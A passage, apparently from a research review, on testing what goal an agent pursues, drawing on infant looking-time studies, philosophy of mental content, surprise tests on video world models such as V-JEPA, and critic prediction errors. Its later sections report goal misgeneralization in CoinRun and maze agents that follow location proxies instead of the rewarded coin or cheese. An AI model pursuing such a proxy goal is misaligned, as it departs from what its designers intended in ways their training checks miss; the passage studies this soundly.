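The first experiment repeated Woodward's switch with a doll and a truck, and the 16 infants responded as hers had. In the second, with 16 more infants, the actor replaced both toys out of sight before the test. An infant who had seen her reach for a white male doll next to a red tow truck now saw a black female doll and an orange dump truck. If the goal had been that particular doll, the infant should have had no expectation, because the doll was gone. But infants still looked longer when the actor reached for the toy from the other category ($F(1,15)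 = 8.15$, $p < 0.05$). The third experiment confirmed that infants of about this age can tell the two dolls apart and the two trucks apart.

In the fourth experiment, 20 infants watched the actor choose between two dolls or between two trucks. She always took the same one, but after the switch the infants looked about equally long whichever toy she reached for ($p = 0.35$). A screen came down between trials, so the infants might have lost track of which toy was which. Spaepen and Spelke therefore ran the test twice more, with 16 infants each time, and kept the toys in view even while they changed places. Infants again showed no reliable difference in looking time, with dolls ($p = 0.14$) or with trucks ($p = 0.39$).

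Spaepen and Spelke conclude that 12-month-olds take a reach to be aimed at a category at least as broad as the everyday words "doll" and "truck". The category may be much broader, since dolls and trucks also differ as human figures and vehicles. The result surprised Spaepen and Spelke because much younger infants use an object's path to work out which object is which, yet these infants had a clear view of each toy's path and did not use it to narrow down the goal. If their conclusion is right, a mind can keep track of individual objects without attaching goals to them.

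The evidence that infants don't attach goals to individual objects is weaker than the evidence that they attach them to categories, because it comes from three experiments in which small groups showed no difference. Spaepen and Spelke also note that their actor always reached to one place before the switch, and that infants might pick out an individual if the toy moved between trials. Woo and colleagues' later results make this more plausible, since three-month-olds inferred an object goal only after the object had moved around. The experiments also can't distinguish kinds from coarse surface features, because an infant who expects the actor to reach for "a doll" would look for as long as one who expects her to reach for "something with eyes".

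### From an actor's goal to an agent's own

The infants in these experiments watched somebody else act, and their looking revealed which goal they attributed to that person. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) applies the same observer design to machines and tests whether a system can represent another agent's preference for a goal object rather than a goal location. A system could do well on these tests even if its own behaviour were directed at locations.

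Human infants show a gap of this sort. At eight or nine months, they can interpret an actor's reach as aimed at a toy. But according to *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, infants of this age often keep searching for an object in its original hiding place after watching it move to a new one. This mistake, called the *A-not-B error*, becomes more common when they have to wait longer before searching, so it may reflect a failure of memory as much as an attachment to the place.

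To study an agent's own goal, the researcher puts the agent in the actor's role and takes the infant's place as observer. Instead of habituating an infant, the researcher trains the agent, then rearranges the scene and records where the agent goes. The same switch of two objects works for a character in a maze or a robot at a table. *Chimpanzees utilize video as reference in a spatiotemporally distant search* describes a version for animals looking for hidden food. The researchers gave five chimpanzees pairs of containers that differed only in side, only in shape or only in colour. For the shape and colour pairs, they switched the containers' sides on a random third of trials, so that a chimpanzee could not succeed by remembering only the side.

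Choices are easier to interpret than looking times. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* reports that looking times can disagree with other measures of what an infant expects, such as predictive gaze. A researcher can also control everything an artificial agent has ever seen and test it thousands of times. But the agent has to be able to act on its goal. If it fails to reach a line in an unfamiliar corner, it may have been pursuing the old corner, or it may navigate badly. The researcher also has to stop the agent from learning during the tests, because a reward for touching the moved line would teach it to follow the line.

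### Five changes to a yellow line

Suppose an agent trains in a square room, which it sees through a camera. In every episode, a yellow line (a thin bar lying on the floor) is in corner A, and the agent earns a reward for touching it. The researcher then freezes the network's weights. Each test episode begins like a training episode, with the agent in the middle of the room and the line in corner A. Once the agent has seen the line, the researcher changes something. The table shows where the agent would go next under each of four possible goals.

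| Change | Goal: corner A | Goal: anything yellow | Goal: any line | Goal: that line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Move.* The line slides to corner B. | A | B | B | B |
| *Recolour.* The line slides to B and turns red, and a yellow ball rolls into C. | A | C | B | B |
| *Replace.* The line leaves by the door, and another yellow line slides into B. | A | B | B | The door |
| *Hide.* The line slides behind a screen in B. | A | Nothing to head for | B, given a memory of the line | B, given a memory of the line |
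| *Duplicate.* The line slides to B, and an identical line slides into C. | A | B or C | B or C | B |

Moving the line shows whether an agent pursues the corner, but it doesn't distinguish between the other goals, which all lead to the same choice. Separating colour from kind requires the recolouring test, and separating a kind from an individual requires the replacement or the duplicate. Hiding the line tests memory as well as the goal. An agent that goes to the screen has not necessarily kept track of an object, because it may only remember where it last saw something yellow.

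Real agents may respond to a mix of object, colour and place. Suppose an agent adds up points for each spot and heads for the highest total, giving 2 points for being corner A, 3 for yellow and 1 for a line. When the yellow line moves to corner B, that corner scores 4 and corner A scores 2, so the agent follows the line and appears to pursue the object. In the recolouring test, the yellow ball scores 3, the empty corner 2 and the red line 1, so the agent goes to the ball. If the researcher repeats that test without the ball, the agent returns to the empty corner. The same preferences make the agent look directed at an object, a colour or a place, depending on the test, so a researcher who ran only one of these tests would draw the wrong conclusion.

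Spaepen and Spelke's infants preferred looking at dolls over trucks in two of the experiments whatever the actor had done, and an agent may likewise have favoured one corner or colour from the start. The researcher should therefore vary which corner and colour fill each role in the tests. The researcher should also vary the ball in the recolouring test, because an agent that avoids unfamiliar balls would go to the red line for that reason alone. "Line" might itself be a surface feature, a long thin outline. To check, the researcher could turn the bar so that it points at the camera and appears as a dot, or put a long thin shadow on the floor as an alternative target.

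### A line and its copy

When the duplicate test ends, the camera shows two identical lines, one in B and one in C. It would show exactly the same image if the original had gone to C and the copy to B. Call this image $I$, and suppose that an agent with no memory goes to B with probability $p$ when it sees $I$. It then finds the original with probability $p$ in one version of the test and with probability $1-p$ at most in the other. If the two versions are equally common, its success rate cannot exceed

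$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Training cannot get a memoryless agent past this limit, because the original and the copy differ only in their history. A person who saw only the final image couldn't tell which line the agent should choose either. Giving the agent its last few images helps only until the lines have been still for longer than those images cover, after which the two versions look the same again.

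An agent with a longer memory can overcome the limit, but it may use a shortcut. If the original always moves before the copy arrives, the agent can always succeed by going to the line that moved first. The researcher has to vary the order and the paths until the agent can succeed consistently only by following the object.

In a typical game, an agent cannot have the same individual object as its goal from one episode to the next, because the game erases the scene at the end of each episode and draws a new one. No path connects the yellow line in one episode with the yellow line in the next, and whether they are the same line makes no difference to anything the agent could see or earn. The Phrase "the very line that it trained on" therefore refers to nothing. The agent can have an individual as its goal only within an episode, by settling on one line and sticking with it. Training with one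 line per episode doesn't encourage this, because an agent that goes for any line earns just as much. To train an agent to stick with one line, a designer would have to add copies during training and reward only the original.

The situation is different for a robot that practises with a real cup, because the cup continues to exist between attempts. Today's cup either is or is not the same one as yesterday's, though the robot may still be unable to tell it from another cup of the same make.

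### The frog and the fly

Philosophers have a well-known reason to doubt that behaviour could settle such questions. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move across its field of view. In a pond these are often flies, but the frog will also snap at an air-gun pellet. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, lists the usual candidates for what the frog's brain state represents: a fly, frog food, or a small, dark, moving thing.

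In one family of theories, the answer depends on the function the state evolved to serve. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that evolution cannot settle the answer. If flies and small, dark, moving things always occurred together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the standard reply that evolution selects a trait *for* the effects that helped. For example, hearts also make a thumping noise, but evolution selected them for pumping blood.

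The frog got its food by detecting small, dark, moving things, and both steps helped it survive, so appealing to what helped it survive doesn't by itself decide between the two. Ruth Millikan picks frog food, because snapping helped the frog only when there was food to catch. Karen Neander picks the small, dark, moving thing, because the frog's eyes and brain never responded to nutritional value. She objects that on Millikan's account a healthy frog makes a mistake whenever it snaps at an inedible pellet, even though nothing in the frog has gone wrong. Bergman thinks there is no single right answer, and that this does no more harm than the vagueness of ordinary words.

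A trained agent's situation closely parallels the frog's. Reward takes the place of survival, and the yellow line and its colour went together in training as flies and dark specks did in the pond. The parties to the dispute can all agree on what the frog does, but they disagree about whether snapping at a pellet is a *mistake*, which depends on what the frog's brain state means. Goal attachment depends only on what redirects the pursuit. Because a passing pellet redirects the frog's tongue, its snapping is attached to a combination of surface features, whichever theory of meaning is right.

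Paul Pietroski illustrates the difference with the kimu, imaginary creatures that enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill each morning to see it. The climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the taste for red spreads only because of this. On Millikan's theory, the state in a kimu's brain represents a place free of snorf. Pietroski suggests that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. This would show that the kimu follow red, just as moving the coin showed what the CoinRun agents followed. It would not settle what the brain state means, because Millikan accepts what her theory implies about it.

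Some pairs of descriptions apply to the same things in every possible environment. Fodor's example is "having three sides" and "having three angles", which are true of exactly the same figures. An agent that pursues one could therefore never move away from the other, so a designer who is worried about where the agent will go can ignore the difference.

A more troublesome version of the objection is that the agent is pursuing a pattern of pixels. A sceptic can describe any behaviour in the yellow-line tests this way, because every change to the line also changes the pixels. Philosophers call this the *distality problem*, the problem of explaining why a brain state should represent something out in the world rather than the light at the eye that carries the information.

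Tyler Burge's answer, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), relies on *perceptual constancy*, the capacity to perceive a property of a thing as the same while the stimulation it causes varies. The size of an object's image is roughly proportional to $s/d$, its real size divided by its distance. A person who walks away from you casts a smaller and smaller image on your retina but does not seem to shrink. For Burge, a sensory state represents the world if and only if it comes from a mechanism that produces this kind of constancy.

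Constancy also suggests a behavioural test. Suppose a researcher trains the agent with a 10-centimetre line one metre away, then offers it a 10-centimetre line and a 20-centimetre line, both two metres away, in a scene with good cues to distance. The longer line casts an image the same size as the training line did, so an agent that follows image size should choose it, while an agent that follows real size should choose the shorter one. The researcher can run a similar test for colour by changing the light in the room.

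A sceptic can still say that the agent follows a longer list of pixel patterns, including the one that appears under blue light. Fred Dretske's answer was to require that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing without limit, so that the list would have no end. Barry Loewer replied that the list ends when the creature dies. For a network with frozen weights, it ends when training does. A better response is to test the agent at distances and in lighting that it never met in training. If it still finds the line, "it pursues the yellow line" has predicted its behaviour in a few words, whereas the sceptic has to add each new pattern to the list afterwards. This makes the yellow line the better explanation but doesn't prove it. Orseau and colleagues reasoned in the same way about AlphaGo.

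Philosophers still dispute how much constancy explains. *Perceptual representations* (Schulte, 2015) combines it with a theory based on biological functions, which Burge rejects. *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (Schulte, 2022) defends this combined view against Justin Garson, who prefers a solution closer to Dretske's. Others deny that constancy is enough for a state to represent anything. Even on Burge's view, constancy connects different images of the same property, such as a certain length or colour, and many objects can share that property. A frog with perfect size constancy would still snap at any fly of the right size.

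## Surprise tests on video and world models

To follow one particular object, an agent needs a record of where the object went while it was out of sight. Researchers look for such a record in video models and world models with a version of the violation-of-expectation test that psychologists use with infants. Predictive models are easier to test than infants in one respect, because they output their predictions.

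### From looking time to prediction error

The researcher shows part of a video to a model that has finished training, and the model predicts the frames that come next. Some models predict the pixels. Others predict an internal code, a long list of numbers that the model computes from each stretch of video. The researcher then measures how far the prediction lies from the frames, or the code for the frames, that actually followed. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, write the calculation as

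$$S(x,a) = d\big(p(f_C(x),\,a),\; f_T(x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the video, $f_C(x)$ is the code for the frames the model is given, and $f_T(x)$ is the code for the frames it must predict. The predictor $p$ may also receive the actions $a$ that an agent took, and $d$ is a distance, such as the average absolute difference. In this literature, "surprise" means the error $S$ and implies no feeling.

One score on its own means little, because a busy street is harder to predict than an empty room whether or not anything impossible happens there. Researchers therefore compare two videos that match except for the impossible event. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, define the score for a pair as

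$$S_{\text{VOE}} = E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}},$$

where each $E$ is the average prediction error over a video. A positive score counts as correct, and a model that guesses gets 50% of pairs right.

Even a matched pair can mislead. Suppose the possible video ends with a board propped up on a box, and the impossible one ends with the board flat on the floor, as if the box had gone. A model that found flat boards harder to predict for some unrelated reason would get this pair right. Many benchmarks therefore use sets of four videos:

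| Opening | Board ends propped up | Board ends flat |
|---|---|---|
| A box is in the way | Possible | Impossible |
| Nothing is in the way | Impossible | Possible |

If a model's error were the sum of one part that depends only on the opening and another that depends only on the ending, the two impossible videos would have the same total error as the two possible ones. A model can therefore get both pairs right only if its error depends on how the opening and the ending fit together.

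### Early tests

*Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to AI with a network that had an external memory. The network produced a probability distribution over its internal variables before each frame and revised it after seeing the frame. The researchers measured surprise as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is larger when the revision is larger. They chose this measure because earlier work had found that it predicts how long people look at things.

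They modelled their test of object persistence on the rotating-screen experiment, using a plank that fell onto a cube and ended up flat on the floor. In the other four tests, objects changed behind a screen, skipped part of their path, fell through a container or stayed behind when their container moved. For each of the five concepts, the network trained on 100,000 ordinary videos and 100,000 controls. Some controls showed planks falling flat with nothing in the way, so the training data already included flat planks.

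Average surprise over 8,000 test pairs was higher for the impossible videos on all five concepts in networks trained on one concept at a time, although results varied considerably between pairs. A network trained on all five together showed the effect for every concept except containment. Piloto and colleagues also rendered the network's prediction for a video in which a cube vanished under a plank. The predicted frames showed the plank resting on the cube, with part of the cube sticking out. But the network had trained on animations very similar to the test videos, so its success might not carry over to ordinary scenes.

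In the same year, Riochet and colleagues released IntPhys, a benchmark of possible and impossible events in simple computer-generated scenes. Two later systems were designed to represent objects. As Xu and Cai describe them, ADEPT (2019) combined coarse object representations with probabilistic reasoning about physics, and its designers compared its surprise with human judgements. PLATO (2022), from Piloto's group, learned its physical expectations from video but represented each scene object by object. Either system's success shows that a model can use objects to predict events, but not that a general-purpose network would learn to represent objects without being designed to.

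### V-JEPA and the move to realistic scenes

The strongest evidence that a general-purpose network can do so comes from V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. During training, researchers hide part of an ordinary video, and the model predicts the internal code for the hidden part from the code for the rest. Because it doesn't have to reproduce pixels, it can ignore unpredictable detail such as fluttering leaves.

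*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA on three benchmarks without training it on any of them. V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer in text, did only slightly better than networks with random weights.

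The untrained networks are a useful control, because one that beats 50% must be exploiting some accidental difference between the videos. On GRASP's tests of whether an unsupported object falls, they averaged 58%. Garrido and colleagues compared five trained versions of a smaller V-JEPA with 20 untrained ones. On object permanence, the trained versions averaged 86% on IntPhys, against 51% for the untrained ones, 71% against 54% on GRASP, and 72% against 53% on InfLevel. The trained versions showed no significant advantage on GRASP's tests of colour constancy, solidity and collisions, or on InfLevel's tests of gravity and solidity. V-JEPA therefore seems to detect an object vanishing more reliably than an object changing colour or passing through something solid.

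A version trained on only 128 hours of video still beat chance on IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues argue that their results challenge the idea that core knowledge has to be built in. The results show that one learning system can acquire some of these expectations from video, but infants might acquire theirs differently.

The scores also depend on how a researcher sets up the test. Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that gave the best result for each model and each property. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed setting for all 2,048 GRASP pairs, and the original V-JEPA scored 50.7%, about chance. Further training on video raised this to 55.6%, and a version also trained on physical measurements over time reached 57.8%.

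V-JEPA left little room for improvement on IntPhys, so Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2*, with 1,416 videos that have realistic lighting, shadows and backgrounds. It tests whether models expect objects to continue to exist, keep their properties, move along unbroken paths and not pass through one another. In every video, an object goes out of view, either behind something or because the camera turns away, and it often stays hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, for example, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and its course either changes or stays the same.

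| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B (generates video) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (answers in text) | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

These figures make the models look better than they are. Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result on the main set. A predictive model could also compare the two videos in a pair, whereas people rated each video separately, with the answer decided by a majority vote of three. The researchers suspect that the models' short memory is one reason for the drop from IntPhys, but the scenes also look quite different, so there may be other causes. The text-answering models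 date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

Training on more lifelike video has not closed the gap. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of head-camera video from three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, and three comparison models, including V-JEPA 2, scored between 52% and 54%. When the researchers plotted surprise frame by frame, the curves for possible and impossible videos looked almost the same, even in a pair that the models got right. A small amount of noise could therefore decide which video had the higher average surprise.

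The highest score on IntPhys 2 comes from a method that is not claimed to understand objects. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) passed each frame through networks trained only on still images, then measured how unevenly the encoding changed from one frame to the next. Four such networks scored between 59% and 62% individually. A majority vote among them scored 77.5%, and a rule that used the network with the most extreme reading scored 93.3%.

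The last figure, 93.3%, is hard to reconcile with the others. If the four networks made independent mistakes, a majority vote with ties broken at random would be right in only about 66% of pairs. At least one network would be right in about 98% of pairs, but reaching 93.3% would require almost always picking a network that was right. Other researchers should reproduce the result before anybody relies on it.

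Even the lower scores matter for interpreting the benchmark, because they match or exceed V-JEPA 2's 57.5% although the method keeps no record of where a hidden object is. Internò and colleagues say that their method does not show that the networks represent physics. It gives a video the same score when the video runs backwards. The code jumps when an object vanishes, and a method can detect the jump without registering that an object was there.

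*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) trained a classifier on V-JEPA 2's internal representations, and it scored 78.4% on IntPhys 2. The classifier learned from labelled examples of possible and impossible events, so its score does not measure the model's surprise. It does suggest that the representations contain relevant information that the model's prediction error does not reveal.

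### Recolouring an object and moving it

Surprise tests come closer to the question of goal attachment when they compare a change in an object's appearance with a change in its position. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, made this comparison in a small world model of about 15 million parameters. It turns each image into a code of 192 numbers and predicts the next code from the current one and the agent's action:

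$$\hat z_{t+1} = \text{pred}(z_t, a_t).$$

The researchers used three simulated environments. In TwoRoom, a dot moves between two rooms; in PushT, a disc pushes a T-shaped block; and in OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. They compared ordinary recordings with recordings in which an object suddenly changed colour or jumped to a random position. The jump raised LeWorldModel's prediction error significantly in all three environments ($p < 0.01$). The colour change raised it less, and the increase was not significant.

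LeWorldModel's predictions therefore seem to depend more on where an object is than on its colour. But the comparison was uneven in PushT, because both the disc and the block jumped while only the block changed colour. The pattern also varied between models. Two other world models, PLDM and DINO-WM, responded significantly to both jumps and colour changes in TwoRoom and PushT, but DINO-WM responded significantly to neither in OGBench-Cube.

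Hristov and colleagues later found that colour does affect LeWorldModel. They changed the block's colour in 256 PushT episodes without moving anything. In 233 of them, turning the block blue, the colour of the disc that pushes it, produced more error than turning it orange, although the two changes altered the image by almost the same amount. The earlier result is compatible with this, since a real effect can fail to reach significance in a particular test, but it shouldn't be taken to show that the model ignores colour.

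Blocks do not normally turn blue, so a model that represents persistent objects might also produce a large error when one suddenly does. To test whether a model depends on colour more generally, a researcher has to show it an object whose colour is unfamiliar throughout.

### Where the error comes from

Two studies from November 2026 question what a correct answer on a surprise test shows. Xu and Cai asked whether the error is larger where and when the impossible event happens. They marked the parts of each video where the possible and impossible versions of the object differed, then compared the score for those parts with the score for the whole scene.

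They applied both scores to 150 pairs from the Physical Concepts dataset, which Piloto's group had introduced with PLATO. The model was an early version of a V-JEPA that trained on recordings from children's head cameras. The two scores gave different verdicts on 43 pairs, or 28.7%:

| | Correct by the whole-scene score | Wrong by the whole-scene score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by the local score | 47 | 24 |
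| Wrong by the local score | 19 | 60 |

In one pair, the whole-scene score was slightly positive (0.0007) because of differences away from the object, so the model got credit for a correct answer. The local score was −0.0318, which means the error around the object was larger in the possible video. This can happen when an object vanishes, because an empty patch of background may be easier to predict than a moving object.

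The disagreement in the table may partly reflect guessing. The model was right on only 44% of pairs by the whole-scene score and 47% by the local one, and two scores that are close to chance will often disagree. The disagreement also shrank to about 11% by the end of training, although accuracy stayed near 50%. Results from better models are more informative. When Xu and Cai counted only the relevant parts of the scene, accuracy on continuity rose from about 68% to 73% for a large V-JEPA trained on internet video. For a smaller one trained on children's recordings, it fell from about 80% to 54%, so most of that model's apparent success came from the rest of the scene.

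Hristov and colleagues asked instead whether impossibility causes the error at all. In their main experiment, a ball dropped towards a platform that was either solid or had a gap in it, then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. The ball could realistically stop only on the solid platform and keep falling only through the gap, so two of the four combinations were possible and two were impossible, as in the four videos of the board and the box.

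Over 256 versions of the scene, V-JEPA 2 had a larger average error when the ball stopped, with either platform. So the impossible event produced more error than the possible one over the gap (a difference of +0.0069) and less error on the solid platform (−0.0067). The two differences almost cancel, as expected if the error depends on the ball's movement and hardly at all on whether the platform could support it. Someone who tested only the gap would have concluded that the model understood support.

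The researchers also tried using the error to flag impossible clips. They chose the threshold that best separated possible from impossible clips in 24 other versions of the scene, then applied it to the 256. Its accuracy was 54%, weighting possible and impossible clips equally. It wrongly flagged 69% of the possible clips, including every one in which the ball landed normally on the solid platform.

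Further controls used 192 videos of objects colliding and falling, with no impossible events. Replacing a stretch of video with a single repeated frame usually raised the error of another version of V-JEPA 2, even though nothing happened during the frozen stretch. Shifting the colours throughout a clip slightly lowered the error. Both results show that the error responds to things other than physical events, although the frozen clips were also unlike most of the model's training data.

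The ball experiment tests solidity and support in one kind of artificial scene, and V-JEPA was already weak on solidity in the tests by Garrido and colleagues. The experiment doesn't overturn V-JEPA's better results on object permanence in those tests. Hristov and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could tell possible from impossible events 58% of the time using V-JEPA 2's encodings, so the encodings contained some physical information even though the prediction error did not reliably reflect it.

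*PhysForce* (2026) takes a more favourable view of V-JEPA's error and uses it as a reward for training a video generator. It argues that the error measures more than how smoothly a video changes, and it cites earlier rewards of this kind that improved physical realism. But it counts the error only in regions where something relevant is changing, and it excludes clips that are static or too chaotic. These precautions address some of the weaknesses that the two critiques found.

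### Predicting a coin and pursuing it

If a future model passed all of these controls, its surprise would show that it predicted where a hidden coin should be, but not that any agent was trying to get the coin. The formula for $S$ contains no reward, goal or choice of action. An agent that collects coins and an agent that avoids them could use the same world model, and would then get the same surprise scores.

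LeWorldModel is a working example. Maes and colleagues trained it without any reward. To make it act, they give a planner a picture of the desired outcome, and the planner searches for actions that bring the predicted code $\hat z_H$ as close as possible to the picture's code $z_g$:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2.$$

Giving the agent a different goal picture changes the outcome it pursues, but doesn't change the world model or its surprise at a teleported block. The encoding does affect what counts as success. If it represents colour strongly, a block in the right place but the wrong colour will still be far from the target, and a surprise test doesn't measure this distance.

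An agent can also pursue a goal without predicting anything. The CoinRun agents had no world model, so a surprise test would have had nothing to measure, but moving the coin revealed a good deal about their goal.

Surprise tests can still rule some goals out. If an agent plans only with the code from its world model, and that code loses all trace of a coin when the coin goes behind a wall, the agent cannot be pursuing that coin. It may still go to the wall out of habit. If a trace remains, the researcher still has to test whether the agent uses it. Similarly, an infant may look longer when a hidden toy vanishes but not reach for it.

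### A coin behind a wall

One way to connect the two is to measure surprise in the critic, the network that estimates future reward. The critic is trained using the temporal-difference error $\delta$, which is also a kind of prediction error. It equals the reward plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one.

Suppose a coin is worth 10, the discount rate $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the agent will collect the coin on its fifth step from now. An accurate critic values this situation at $0.9^4 \times 10 = 6.561$. The agent takes one step, and the coin passes behind a wall. If the critic's estimate still includes the coin, which is now four steps away, the new value is $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$, and the error is

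$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 7.29 - 6.561 = 0.$$

If the estimate drops to zero because the coin is out of view, the error is

$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 6.561 \approx -6.56.$$

The table continues the example with a coin that stays hidden for two steps. Each error is from the step that brought the agent to that distance.

| Steps to the coin | Coin visible? | Value if the critic keeps the coin | Error | Value if the critic drops the coin | Error |
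|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | 6.56 | – | 6.56 | – |
| 4 | No | 7.29 | 0 | 0 | −6.56 |
| 3 | No | 8.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 | +8.10 |
| 1 | Yes | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

A critic that stops counting the coin in its value estimate when the coin disappears thus produces a negative error at that point and a positive one when the coin comes back. The agent may collect the coin whether or not its critic does this, so its score would not reveal the difference.

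The test can also include an impossible event. When the agent is four steps away, the researcher removes the wall during the agent's next step and reveals either the coin or an empty floor. For a critic whose value estimate still includes the hidden coin, the errors are 0 and −7.29. For one whose estimate no longer includes it, they are +7.29 and 0. Subtracting one error from the other, as surprise tests on video models do, gives 7.29 for both critics, because the value from before the wall was removed cancels out. To tell the critics apart, the researcher has to look at the two errors separately or compare their absolute values.

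The wall could also hide a change of colour. If it comes down to reveal a blue coin, the error should stay near zero in a critic that values coins of any colour, and fall to about −7.29 in one that values only yellow things. The agent's world model, if it has one, might produce a large error in both cases. Comparing the critic's error with the world model's would distinguish registering a colour from valuing it.

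None of the surprise experiments described above measured a critic's error in this way. Maes and colleagues had nearly everything they needed to do so, since some of their comparison agents learned values and were trained using the same combination of reward, next value and current value. But they ran their surprise tests only on the world models.

Several things could produce a misleading result:

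- **The critic may value the wall or the place.** If coins were usually behind walls in training, its estimate could stay high with no record of this coin. The researcher should include episodes in which the agent sees the coin leave before reaching the same wall. The value should then fall.
- **The critic may be averaging.** Suppose it has no memory, and in training a coin was behind such a wall half the time. Its best estimate is half of 7.29, which gives an error of −3.28. A partial drop therefore need not mean that the critic has partly remembered the coin.
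- **The wall may block the way.** If going round it adds two steps, the correct value falls to 5.90 and the error is about −1.25, even though the critic has kept the coin. The wall should hide the coin without making it harder to reach.
- **The actor may be unable to find a hidden coin.** A critic estimates the reward that this particular agent will earn. If the agent always wanders off when a coin disappears, a low value is accurate, whether or not the critic retains information about the coin.
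- **The situation may be new.** A critic that has never met a wall could give almost any value. The researcher needs to measure its error when the same wall appears without hiding the coin.

A critic could pass all of these checks even if the agent doesn't pursue the coin, because the actor may have learned a different proxy, as in CoinRun. The researcher would therefore also have to record where the agent goes when the coin is hidden. If the coin slides behind one of two identical walls, an agent pursuing it should go to that wall.

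## Places, colours and shapes as goals in game-playing agents

The simplest way to test what an agent pursues is to move the rewarded object. Langosco and colleagues did this in two games, CoinRun and a maze, and in both the agents' behaviour depended heavily on location. Later experiments removed location as a cue and tested whether agents follow an object's colour or its shape.

### Past the coin and through the wall

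An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them on its way through a CoinRun level, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see. When the coin was moved, agents trained with it always at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline predicts. The coin may therefore have attracted them weakly, although a coin in an unusual place could also have made some agents get stuck before they reached the end.

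Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it, and doing so in more levels increased this further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem allows training with so few of these levels to end in a policy that ignores the coin, but here training produced a better one.

The researchers also compared the critic's estimates of future reward for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference.

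The critic might have assigned high value to being far to the right or to the wall that stood there. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been, so an agent that moved to where the estimate was highest would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

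The actor had therefore learned to move in a direction, while the critic had learned to base its estimate on a landmark. Hiding the coin would not test this critic for object permanence, because its estimate never depended on the coin.

### A mouse between the cheese and the corner

In the first maze game, the agent is a mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

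They then trained other agents with the cheese at a random spot in a square region around the corner, and varied the side of the region from 1 to 16 squares. In a large region, the corner is a poor guide to where the cheese is. Agents trained with larger regions found the cheese more often when it could be anywhere, but agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents in detail. In its training mazes, the cheese was always within the top right five-by-five squares of a 25-by-25 grid. They tested it in 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the route to the cheese split off from the route to the top right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "it goes to the corner" is a poor description of its behaviour.

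Three distances correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three was larger. Leaving out the distance to the corner lowered the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

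The cheese therefore attracts the mouse more strongly when the cheese is near the corner. In an example from an online post with the same title (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the mouse detoured four squares for cheese near the corner but would not detour two squares for cheese further from it. An agent that added a fixed value for cheese to a fixed value for the corner would not behave like this.

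The effect of straight-line distance is also odd, because discounting penalises steps and the mouse cannot walk through walls. It suggests that visually close cheese attracts the mouse even when the path to it is long. But straight-line distance and path distance from the fork are usually correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate, and Mini and colleagues are less confident about this effect.

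Dorn, Alex and Krueger found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that the agents' choice among these goals was often inexplicable.

### Editing the cheese signal

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. About halfway through, it turns the maze image into 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. In 11 of these channels, the position of the high numbers moved with the cheese.

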